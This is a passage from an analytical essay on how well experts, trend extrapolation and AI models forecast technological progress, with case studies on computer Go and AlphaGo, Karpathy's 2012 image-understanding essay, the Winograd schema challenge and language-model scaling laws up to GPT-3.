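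*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared cost forecasts made in various earlier years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which specialists give a range of possible costs and the likelihood of each in interviews or surveys. Others came from formulas. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings bring the cost down to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of where it started. A version of Moore's law assumes a fixed percentage fall each year instead.

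Overall, the formulas did better than the experts, but every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs also tended to be narrower than the formulas' ranges, so the experts seem to have been more confident with less reason.

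The experts made the mistake that the argument predicts, but so did the formulas, which have no experience of how hard the work is. Much of the error must therefore have had another cause, most obviously that past data didn't contain the coming changes. Closeness to the work can explain, at most, why the experts did worse than the formulas. Solar panels and wind turbines also got cheaper along fairly smooth curves, where trend extrapolation should do well, so its success there doesn't show that it can predict a sudden discovery.

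The experts may have known more than their forecasts showed. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex each component's design is and how much it must be adapted to each site, rather than estimating costs. Analysts then look up how fast costs have usually fallen for technologies with similar ratings. Sievert and colleagues checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, and the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The history of these technologies was already known, so new ones may be harder to project. Still, the results suggest that specialists can describe a technology reliably even when they can't turn the description into a forecast. If so, a forecaster should ask AI researchers what a system still can't do and why, and work out the timing separately.

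### Which research will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether AI researchers can predict results in their own field. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which had worked better on a set of benchmarks. The human test used 45 difficult pairs on five topics in language-model research. For each topic they recruited five researchers with relevant experience, 25 in all, who spent about nine minutes on each pair.

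The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best researcher on each topic, accuracy was still only 60.0%, and this figure is inflated because they used the same questions to choose the best researchers and to score them.

The researchers didn't agree much either. On average, an individual's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's own answer counts toward the majority. On these pairs, the researchers mostly didn't know what would work, and they don't seem to have shared one strong and mistaken belief about it. Wen and colleagues did find one shared weakness, which was that mathematically complex ideas often misled people when those ideas didn't work.

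A language model did better after training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), and 77% of the full test of 1,585 pairs. Random guessing would get 29 or more of the 45 right about 4% of the time, so the smaller result is only suggestive. The larger test leaves little doubt that published research contains clues about which ideas will work. Without the training, the same model scored about 52% on the full test, even when it could search earlier papers, so the improvement came from the thousands of examples with known outcomes. A human researcher sees the results of far fewer experiments, and journals seldom publish the failures.

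On the hard cases, closeness to the field wasn't enough for experts to predict reliably which of two ideas would work better. Wen and colleagues didn't test anyone from outside the field, so the experiment doesn't show that closeness hurts judgment. Each pair of ideas came from a paper that compared them directly, so the experts were predicting differences between published methods. Knowing that one training method will beat another is little help in predicting when either will lead to a breakthrough.

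*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models forecast scientific advances. Its test, CUSP, covers 4,760 results in eight areas of science, published between January 2024 and March 2026. For each result, the models could be asked to say whether it would happen by a given date, choose the method that would achieve it, propose a method of their own or name the month it would appear. The main scores come from results that appeared after a model's training data ended.

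The models were good at recognising methods. GPT-5.4, the best of them, picked the right method out of four 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen, all six scored between about 45% and 53%, where guessing would score 50%. They also predicted advances later than they happened, with a median error of four to 26 months, depending on the model.

Although there are several problems with the inference, this result suggests that forecasts can be late even when the forecaster has never experienced the difficulty of the work. A language model has no career to protect and no memory of ten frustrating years in a laboratory, so if its forecasts are also late, part of the cause would lie in the task itself.

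The yes-or-no questions don't quite measure whether a field is ready for an advance. In half of the comparison, the questioners changed a detail of a real result so that the right answer became "no". One altered question added the condition that metal particles be smaller than two nanometres. To answer correctly, a model has to tell the exact finding from a slightly altered version. GPT-5.4 reached only about 60% even when it could search the web freely, including for papers that had already reported the results, so the questions are a poor measure of foresight.

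The date questions have a different flaw. Wu and colleagues built them from published results, so every advance in the test had happened by March 2026, and advances that seemed just as likely but haven't happened are missing. This selection would make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look late, as in the example of the historian who collected the dice players' forecasts just before they succeeded. One question was about a result that wasn't yet known. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. But a question like this can be scored within a month only if the result comes early.

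People also did better than GPT-4o in a comparison on 100 advances in AI, where both received the same evidence from before each result. The people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and the dates they predicted were closer. This suggests that the evidence contained useful clues that GPT-4o missed. However, the people had an advantage because they took the test after many of the results had come out. They skipped any results they recognised, but they still knew roughly how AI had developed in the meantime. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models in the study.

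Finally, language models learn from what people have written. If scientists' papers and interviews are too cautious about the future, a model may have learned that caution, and its late forecasts would partly copy the human error. So CUSP gives some reason to think that research is hard for anybody to forecast, but it can't separate the difficulty of the task from habits the models learned from people.

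### Late on average, but closer to the truth

These studies suggest that closeness to a problem can push all of a person's judgments in one direction and can also make them less scattered. Both effects change a forecaster's typical error, which is √(b² + s²), where b is the average error and s is the standard deviation of the errors around that average.

Suppose a specialist's predicted dates are four years too late on average, with a standard deviation of three years. A generalist's are right on average but have a standard deviation of eight years. The specialist's typical error is √(16 + 9), or five years, and the generalist's is eight, so the specialist is still the better person to ask. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the specialist's predictions will be too late about nine times in ten, and the generalist's only half the time. A collection of late forecasts would therefore make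 the specialist look worse.

Subtracting the four-year bias would bring the specialist's typical error down to three years, but we would first need a record of past forecasts long enough to show that the bias was steady. The results from the medical school and the NIH were opposite, so we should not assume which direction the bias runs in.

Most of these studies, though, asked people to choose between ideas, where bias matters less. A reviewer who scores every proposal one point too low still ranks the best one first. Li's finding that expertise outweighs bias can't be assumed to hold for questions about timing, because a forecaster who puts every breakthrough four years too late gets every date wrong. Testing whether it holds requires dated forecasts from specialists and generalists on the same questions, such as those the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected on AI.

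## Image understanding and Go, 2012 to 2016

Before 2016, few people recorded forecasts about AI that we can now score. But in two cases, one about a photograph and the other about the board game Go, researchers recorded enough of their reasoning for us to compare it with what happened.

### A foot on the scale

Andrej Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, asked what a computer would need to know to understand a funny photograph. Karpathy was then a doctoral student at Stanford University and later ran AI at the carmaker Tesla. In the photograph, a man is weighing himself while President Barack Obama, behind him, presses a foot on the scale and people in the background laugh.

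Karpathy's list of requirements starts with seeing. The computer would have to notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, recognise Obama from a few pixels, and infer the scale from the way the man is standing, because it is almost invisible against the background. It would need enough physics to know that a foot pressing on a scale raises the reading. The hardest items are about what people know and feel. The computer would have to understand that the man can't see Obama's foot, that people are sensitive about their weight, and that the number is about to confuse him. It would also have to understand that the onlookers are laughing because they know about the foot and he doesn't, and that it's funnier because Obama is the president.

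The standard tests of 2012 were far simpler. In ImageNet, a program chose a single label for a whole picture, and in Pascal VOC it also drew boxes around objects. Karpathy thought the state of the field was "pathetic" next to the real task. "We are very, very far and this depresses me," he wrote. He disagreed with people who expected much more data and a clever learning algorithm to be enough. He thought many crucial pieces were missing and the right training data would be hard to get, and that a computer might even need a body and years of experience in the world.

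On 6 May 2022, nine and a half years later, Roman Ring of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind showed how a new system, Flamingo, answered questions about the same photograph. The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* reports that Karpathy called the result "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some answers were wrong, and the questions had steered the system heavily. He couldn't tell whether Flamingo had understood the joke, but thought it was "clearly on track to" do so.

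DeepMind had built Flamingo in roughly the way that Karpathy had doubted would work. It joined a model trained on pictures to a large language model, which learns by predicting the next word of a text (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022). It then trained the combination on 43 million web pages, about two billion captioned pictures and 27 million short videos. All of this data came from the web, nobody had labelled it for machine learning, and Flamingo had no body.

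Later systems were better at interpreting images. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* quotes a tester of a picture-describing service for blind people who had "never emotionally understood the power of a picture" before using it. In *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o explains a joke about someone who plans to start a task at 8:00, notices that it is 8:05, and decides to wait until 9:00. This joke is easier to explain than the Obama photograph because much of it is in the caption. The photograph is no longer a reliable test, because Karpathy's explanation has been on the web since 2012 and later models may have learned the answer from it.

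Karpathy gave no date, so we can't measure his error in years, and "very, very far" could just about describe a decade. He was right that important pieces were missing, since nobody in 2012 had anything like Flamingo's language model. But he seems to have overestimated how many separate discoveries the task needed. One kind of training supplied much of what he listed at once, probably because people who write about pictures also write about mirrors, weight and embarrassment.

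A person can also understand the joke without getting every item on the list right. Karpathy thought the scene was a hallway, but according to the caption reproduced in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024), it was a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. Listing everything a person might work out in half a second helps us appreciate human vision, but it is a poor way to estimate how long a machine will take to match it.

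### Why Go was hard for computers

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A traditional chess program tries out possible sequences of moves and judges the positions they lead to, and both steps are harder in Go.

Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, puts the number of possible sequences of moves at about 35⁸⁰ for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ for Go. These figures assume about 35 choices at each of 80 turns in chess, and 250 at each of 150 turns in Go. To look four moves ahead, a chess program must consider 35⁴ sequences, or about 1.5 million, while a Go program must consider 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion.

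The other difficulty is judging the resulting positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and whether a group is safe may depend on a fight that hasn't started on the other side of the board.

Early Go programs relied on patterns, often made by hand, and did little or no searching across the whole board (Müller 2015, *Computer Go Research*). In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Müller's list of programs' wins against people begins in 1991 with a 17-stone handicap, which had fallen to 11 by the end of the decade. In 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the New York Times suggested that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer" (quoted in *Notch one more for computers*).

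Until 2006, Go programs were no stronger than an average amateur, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method that changed this. The French programmer Rémi Coulom helped invent the method. From a given position, the program plays many quick, largely random games to the end and counts the wins, which avoids the problem of judging the position directly.

Suppose Black wins 560 of 1,000 random games after move A, but only 480 of 1,000 after move B. Move A looks better, so the program runs more of its next simulations on A and White's best replies, and searches the most promising lines most deeply. Random games are a crude guide, because when only one reply would save a group of stones, random play will usually miss it. But the programmer doesn't have to tell the computer what a good position looks like.

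Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, used this method to beat the professional Yoshio Ishida, a former five-time Japanese champion, in March 2013. In 2014 programs still received a four-stone handicap against professionals.

### What AlphaGo added

DeepMind's program AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal connections. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that the policy network proposes likely moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 choices. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.

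DeepMind trained the policy and value networks in stages. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million examples. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. DeepMind then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which it played against versions of itself and the training strengthened whatever led to wins. After this stage it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an established Go program, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017). DeepMind then used it to generate 30 million positions from self-play, and trained the value network to predict the winner from each.

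During a game, AlphaGo scores a new position by combining the value network's estimate, v, with the result of quickly playing the game out, z. The combined score is (1 − λ)v + λz, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an estimate of 0.2 is slightly favourable. If the quick game then ends in a win, equal weights give a score of 0.6. Combining the two can reduce the effect of both errors in the network's estimate and careless moves in the quick game.

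Silver and Hassabis, who led the work, stressed that the policy network on its own could beat the best existing programs without searching ahead, although those programs built enormous search trees. They described the value network's task as "a problem so hard it was believed to be impossible". So even the people who knew the project best presented part of their result as something the field hadn't thought possible.

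In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in a closed match, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

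### What people had expected

In June 2012, dozens of winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, met to mark the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. In one session, somebody asked when computers would beat people at Go. Ken Thompson, who had invented the Unix operating system and pioneered computer chess, answered first. He recalled a chess championship around 1980 where everyone except him had been much too optimistic about when a computer would beat the world champion. He himself had predicted 2011, but Deep Blue did it in 1997.

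The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. A fair number of people chose ten years. Only one person thought it would take less than ten, and the room laughed. That person was right, as AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later.

The vote is hard to interpret as a forecast, though. "Ninety years" could have meant "within ninety years" or "about ninety years from now", and new hands went up at fifty, which suggests people understood the question differently. Someone who expected the result within ten years could have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten", thinking the moderator now meant something sooner. Many people never voted. It also wasn't quite clear what would count, since the best programs were already beating strong amateurs. Thompson had also just warned everyone against optimism.

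Few in that audience were Go programmers, so the vote reflects the views of eminent computer scientists in general more than those of people working on computer Go. The lone optimist gave poor reasons, including progress in analysing facial expressions, which has no bearing on Go.

Coulom's forecast is a better test, because in 2014 he knew as much about computer Go as almost anyone. After a match that spring, a journalist from Wired asked him when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that reproduces part of the article, includes both his answer and the journalist's view that ten years might be too optimistic. Almost all programmers thought machines would win eventually, but many Go players doubted even that. Will Lockhart, who was directing a documentary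 about the game, said that people who understood the strength of professionals were less sure.

In May 2014, a reader called Alex Lamb asked in the comments under the blog post whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go. Another commenter was sure that people had tried "lots of buzzwords". Lamb explained that he meant a specific method that had worked on other games, but added that it wouldn't match the best Go programs. Deep neural networks and reinforcement learning were the main ingredients of AlphaGo, which played Fan Hui about seventeen months later. A 2012 book on reinforcement learning had also identified what was missing, a fast and accurate way to learn the value of a position, but called reinforcement learning a poor fit for Go at the time.

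Coulom's "maybe ten years" had become a firmer claim by January 2016, when *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published in *Nature*, described beating a professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna told Conn that many experts hadn't expected it within the next decade. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that AI researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, repeats that the result came a decade before many experts thought possible. By Coulom's estimate, it came about eight years early.

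### The people who expected it sooner

The policy researcher Miles Brundage objected to this account in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), just before the Lee Sedol match. He points out that nobody had properly surveyed experts on Go, and that claims about what "experts" thought were based on a few selected remarks. He and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before DeepMind announced its result.

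At a conference in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker and so was an insider on the methods, said five years at most. Brundage also cites Alex Champandard, who recalled that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's victory generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large organisation could speed up progress in Go.

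Both reports come from memory and appeared after the Fan Hui match, so they deserve less weight than predictions written down in advance. The predictions are also weaker than they might seem. Bowling gave an upper limit, so any date up to 2020 would have proved him right. Champandard's group gave no date, but it named a condition for faster progress that turned out to matter a great deal.

Hiroshi Yamashita made a more exact prediction. Like Coulom, he knew from experience how hard it was to write a strong Go program, but he based his date on the curve of programs' past improvement. In 2011 he extended the curve and concluded that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early.

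According to the Wired article, Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also predicted in 2007 that a computer would beat the best Go players in about ten years. He was right to within a year or so, but he expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part, and AlphaGo depended on them. His forecast, like Wells's novel in the case of artificial radioactivity, came close to the date without describing how the result would come about.

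This table compares the forecasts with the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016.

| Made in | By | Expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | The New York Times | about 2097, or later | at least 81 years too late |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | about 2017 | about 1 year too late |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| June 2012 | Those who voted for ten years or more | 2022 or later | 6 years or more too late, if they meant what they seemed to |
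| Spring 2014 | Rémi Coulom | about 2024 | about 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | by 2020 | none |

These are the forecasts that someone happened to remember or print, so the proportion that were too late means little. The differences between individual forecasters are more informative. Three people who built game-playing programs were roughly right, while one who knew the programs of 2014 as well as anyone was off by eight years. Closeness to the problem doesn't by itself explain the difference in their accuracy.

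### One stone a year

Yamashita's approach can be checked with arithmetic. Go programs had been gaining about one stone of strength a year for decades. Müller's figures fit this fairly well. They fall from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 by 2000 at the latest, a gain of at least two-thirds of a stone a year.

In June 2012 the program Zen held a rank of 5 dan on KGS, a website where people and programs play Go. Dan ranks are the grades of strong players, and among amateurs one grade is worth about one stone. Katja Grace had collected Zen's ratings for *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), so the figures were public well before AlphaGo. The best professionals were less than five stones stronger than a 5-dan amateur. At one stone a year, Zen would need up to five years to catch them:

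2012 + 5 stones ÷ 1 stone a year = 2017

In March 2012 Zen beat one of the world's best players with a four-stone handicap, which implies a similar date, 2016. The ranks are uncertain by a stone or two. For example, in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* that month, yoyoma (2012) announced that Zen had already gained another grade, and another member objected that the time limits favoured computers. An error of two stones either way widens the range to between 2014 and 2019, which still excludes Coulom's 2024.

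This calculation benefits from hindsight. The data were available in 2012, but the version with Zen's rank was made after AlphaGo's victory, when everyone knew which curve to pick. Yamashita's 2011 forecast is stronger evidence because he made it before the outcome was known.

The trend also looked less reliable in 2014 than it does now. Programs were still getting four stones against professionals, as Zen had in 2012, and Brundage notes that progress in the top KGS rank had slowed. Coulom's answer implies a gain of four stones in ten years, or 0.4 stones a year. That is slower than in earlier decades, but faster than the handicaps had changed since 2012. Someone who gave the most weight to recent experience could reasonably have reached his date.

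Go programs improved unevenly. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest ratings on a server where Go programs play one another. Yamashita described slow improvement up to 2012, after the arrival of Monte Carlo methods, and a big jump with deep learning in 2016. The server has no ratings between 2012 and 2015, so the graph can't show when the rise began. But a forecaster who had seen only the slow period, and had assumed that no new methods would appear, would have predicted a late date.

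The long-run trend gave nearly the right date partly because a new method arrived in time to sustain it. That could have been luck, but Monte Carlo tree search had also been a new method in 2006, and programs had kept improving before and after it. Extending a trend that includes such changes means assuming that people will keep finding new methods. Coulom could see how much further his own method might go, but the trend also reflected what other people tended to invent.

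The other programs improved more slowly than AlphaGo. In the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, posted after the Fan Hui match, players argued over whether Zen had beaten a professional with a two-stone handicap. A month earlier, Crazy Stone had lost an even game to another professional. If these programs gained one stone a year, they would have closed a two-stone gap with professionals around 2018, still six years earlier than Coulom had expected.

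### A large team with a large computer

Coulom made his guess when computer Go was a field of small projects. At an event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. In October 2015 AlphaGo used 1,202 processors. Brundage puts DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people, while one or two people at Facebook worked on its rival program. One commenter on the 2014 blog post also guessed ten more years, but said it was hard to predict because so little money went into Go research.

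The extra hardware accounts for much of AlphaGo's lead. DeepMind tested versions with hardware ranging from 48 processors and one graphics chip to 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Their ratings on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, went from about 2,200 points to well over 3,000. A player 800 points ahead should win about 99% of games. Brundage estimates that the smallest version would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

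Brundage may give hardware slightly too much credit. A policy network that beats the best programs without using search itself is a real advance in method. Neural networks were also improving Go programs across the field, including those built by much smaller teams. Facebook's program rose by two or three grades within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its programmer had added neural networks. DeepMind had the same method and the resources to use it on a large scale.

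DeepMind's program beat Fan Hui, a professional Go player, in October 2015, but the public didn't learn of the match until late January 2016. For more than three months, people at DeepMind knew that a program had beaten a professional, while others could still sensibly have discussed when it might happen. This is an example of Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge, because anyone outside DeepMind knew less than the best-informed people did.

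Once DeepMind published its results, outsiders could forecast much better. Brundage extrapolated the measured relationship between graphics chips and Elo points from two seconds of computing time per move to about five minutes. He estimated that AlphaGo would reach around 3,500 points, roughly Lee's level, without counting any improvement in the program. He also noted that Hassabis, who had seen the latest version play, seemed confident. The day before the match, Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

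Lee had said he was confident of winning. He understood Go far better than Brundage did, but DeepMind had kept improving AlphaGo in the five months between its games against Fan Hui and its match with Lee. Expert commentators also misjudged AlphaGo during the match. They first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but it proved decisive.

Coulom can't fairly be blamed for missing DeepMind's unpublished work. But he could have known in 2014 that Google had just bought DeepMind, whose programs taught themselves to play video games, and that almost nobody had yet spent serious money on Go. The experts at Champandard's gathering did take the lack of spending into account. If Coulom had said "ten years, unless a large company decides to do it", he would still have used his knowledge of the existing programs, and he would also have told people what to watch for.

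## Language models and GPT-3, 2017 to 2023

When Yudkowsky asked his panel in 2017 for the least impressive feat that would still be impossible in two years, two researchers eventually answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding on which a recent program had scored between 50% and 60%, and felt "quite confident" that nobody would reach 80% or 90% within two years by any technique. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was present, and Yudkowsky says everyone knew that if they named something too easy, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it.

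Most of the panel also agreed that AGI was very far off, but they gave no date. We can check the two answers because they had a deadline.

### The pronoun test

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. A program taking the test receives one sentence of the pair, picked at random, and has to identify what is too large or too small.

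The pairs make it difficult to score well with shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will get one sentence right and the other wrong, scoring about 50%, the same as guessing. The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve by counting which words go together. A sentence saying that a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People should get nearly every question right, ideally without noticing that the sentence was ambiguous.

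The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010. As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall, it seemed far beyond the technology of the time, because the answers appeared to require common sense about objects and people. This is how the best scores changed, according to their timeline and, for 2018, *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023):

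| Date | Best score |
|---|---|
| 2016 | not much better than 50%, in a public competition |
| 2018 | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | 89.0%, on a related test called WNLI |
| November 2019 | 90.1% |

The early figures are uncertain, probably because teams used different selections of sentences. Yudkowsky mentions a paper, from within 44 days of the panel, that reported scores of up to 70%, while *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* describes a 2018 score of 57.1% as the first better than chance. But none of these figures reaches 80%.

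Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the forecaster had one year left, which puts the deadline around the end of 2018 or the start of 2019. The prediction held, but it would have failed with a deadline a year later, because programs passed 80% on the related test by June 2019 and 90% on the original by November.

The near miss shows how little warning the scores gave, and isn't evidence of bad judgment. The scores rose by about seven points from 2016 to 2018, or three and a half points a year. At that rate a program would have reached 90% in about 2027. Instead the best score rose by almost 18 points in six months. Yamashita had predicted the date in Go to within a year by extending the curve of past results, but the same method would have failed badly here.

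The sudden rise came from a change of method. Researchers took large language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on pronoun problems. Such models' ability to predict text had improved more steadily, but few people outside the field were following that trend.

Nobody kept a similar table for the dishwasher prediction, but it also seems to have held for its two years, though the panellist didn't specify the kitchen or how much breakage was acceptable. Robots generally improved slowly in these years. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, AI experts surveyed in 2016 had expected faster progress in robotics than there was, and slower progress in language. A general tendency to find one's own work difficult doesn't easily explain why the same group made errors in both directions.

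### Critics who expected the test to fall

Some people had predicted that programs would beat the Winograd test without gaining common sense. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who was building the test, that it would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and teach nobody anything about understanding. Two months later another researcher, Ed Hovy, said it was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

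Kocijan and Davis wrote their history of the test with coauthors including Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the claim that larger language models lead to intelligence. They conclude that Hofstadter, Hovy and three other doubters were right, and that solving the sentences doesn't show common sense, let alone intelligence. If so, the researcher on the 2017 panel overestimated the test more than they underestimated AI.

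Hofstadter's warning that engineers would build tricks for one narrow type of question fits only some of the later results. It fits some of the 2019 systems, which had extra training on pronoun problems, but in May 2020 a general-purpose model called GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the same sentences with no special training. Its makers found some of the test sentences in its training text, but estimated that this had only a small effect on the score.

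### What a scaling law predicts

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text, and a lower average means better predictions.

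In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It could answer questions about a document without training on that task. They reported that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion" with size, meaning that multiplying the size by a given factor raised the score by about the same amount each time.

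Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned this kind of observation into a formula. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and varied the amount of text and the computing power. When they divided the computing power well between a larger model and more training, the loss closely followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the amount of computation in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the number of calculations a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations a second. C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days. The relationship held as the amount of computation grew by a factor of about a hundred million.

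Multiplying the computing power C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Another factor of ten reduces the remaining loss by 11% again. Halving the loss requires 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power.

Small changes in loss matter. At one petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which corresponds to a typical probability of 7% for the correct token. At a thousand petaflop-days, the loss is 1.88 and the typical probability is 15%. A thousand times the computation therefore more than doubles the probability the model typically gives the correct token across the text it reads.

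The formula has a great advantage over the Winograd scores for forecasting. It extrapolates an unusually smooth trend to give a number for a model that nobody has built yet, and forecasters don't need to know what new idea will make the model work.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to end. People don't write predictably, so no model can predict text perfectly and the loss can't fall to zero. They also found that two of their own formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier. They thought this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

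Later researchers have kept the general shape of the scaling laws but changed the details. According to *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), Hoffmann and colleagues published a similar law with different coefficients in 2022, and the best fit can depend on the type and size of model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant to the formula for the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, and treats the laws as local descriptions of what experimenters have measured. A forecaster can therefore trust a scaling law more for the next model or two than for a model ten thousand times larger.

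### What it leaves out

The formula predicts how well a model will guess the next token, but not whether it will be able to add, translate or write a poem. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which particular inventions are behind it.

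For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of the same general design. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind and more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The researchers extended the measured curve to a hundred times more computing power, and the loss departed from the prediction only slightly, if at all.

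They also showed the models some worked examples, then gave them 2,000 problems in each of ten kinds of arithmetic. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly only half the time, and was right less than 10% of the time on everything harder. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time. It got 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions right, but only about a quarter of the four-digit problems.

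Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size, with its exponent of 0.076, predicts that the loss will fall by about 18% between the two models. Researchers could not have worked out from that figure that accuracy on three-digit subtraction would rise from below 10% to 94%. GPT-3 does not seem to have memorised the answers. When Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, they found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes that a child working out the sum might make, such as forgetting to carry a 1.

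Other abilities didn't appear at all. GPT-3 could almost never read a word written backwards, though it could remove stray punctuation from the middle of a word about two-thirds of the time. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Someone who had predicted GPT-3's loss perfectly would still have had to guess which of these tasks it could do.

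Some abilities improve more gradually. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose smoothly with model size, so a forecaster could have extended that curve as well. But it is hard to know beforehand which tasks will improve smoothly, as TriviaQA did, and which will improve suddenly, as subtraction did.

### "Not the path forward"

Results on the LAMBADA test show how a reasonable extrapolation could mislead researchers. A model has to supply the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. Earlier in 2020, other researchers had noticed that one record-holding model was twice the size of the previous one but scored only 1.5 points higher. Brown and colleagues report that these researchers argued that expanding hardware and data by further factors of ten was "not the path forward".

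The previous record was 68.0%, from a model with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was about ten times larger, which is a little under three and a half doublings. At 1.5 points per doubling, the trend implied a score of about 73%. When GPT-3 simply continued the passages, it scored 76.2%, a little above the trend.

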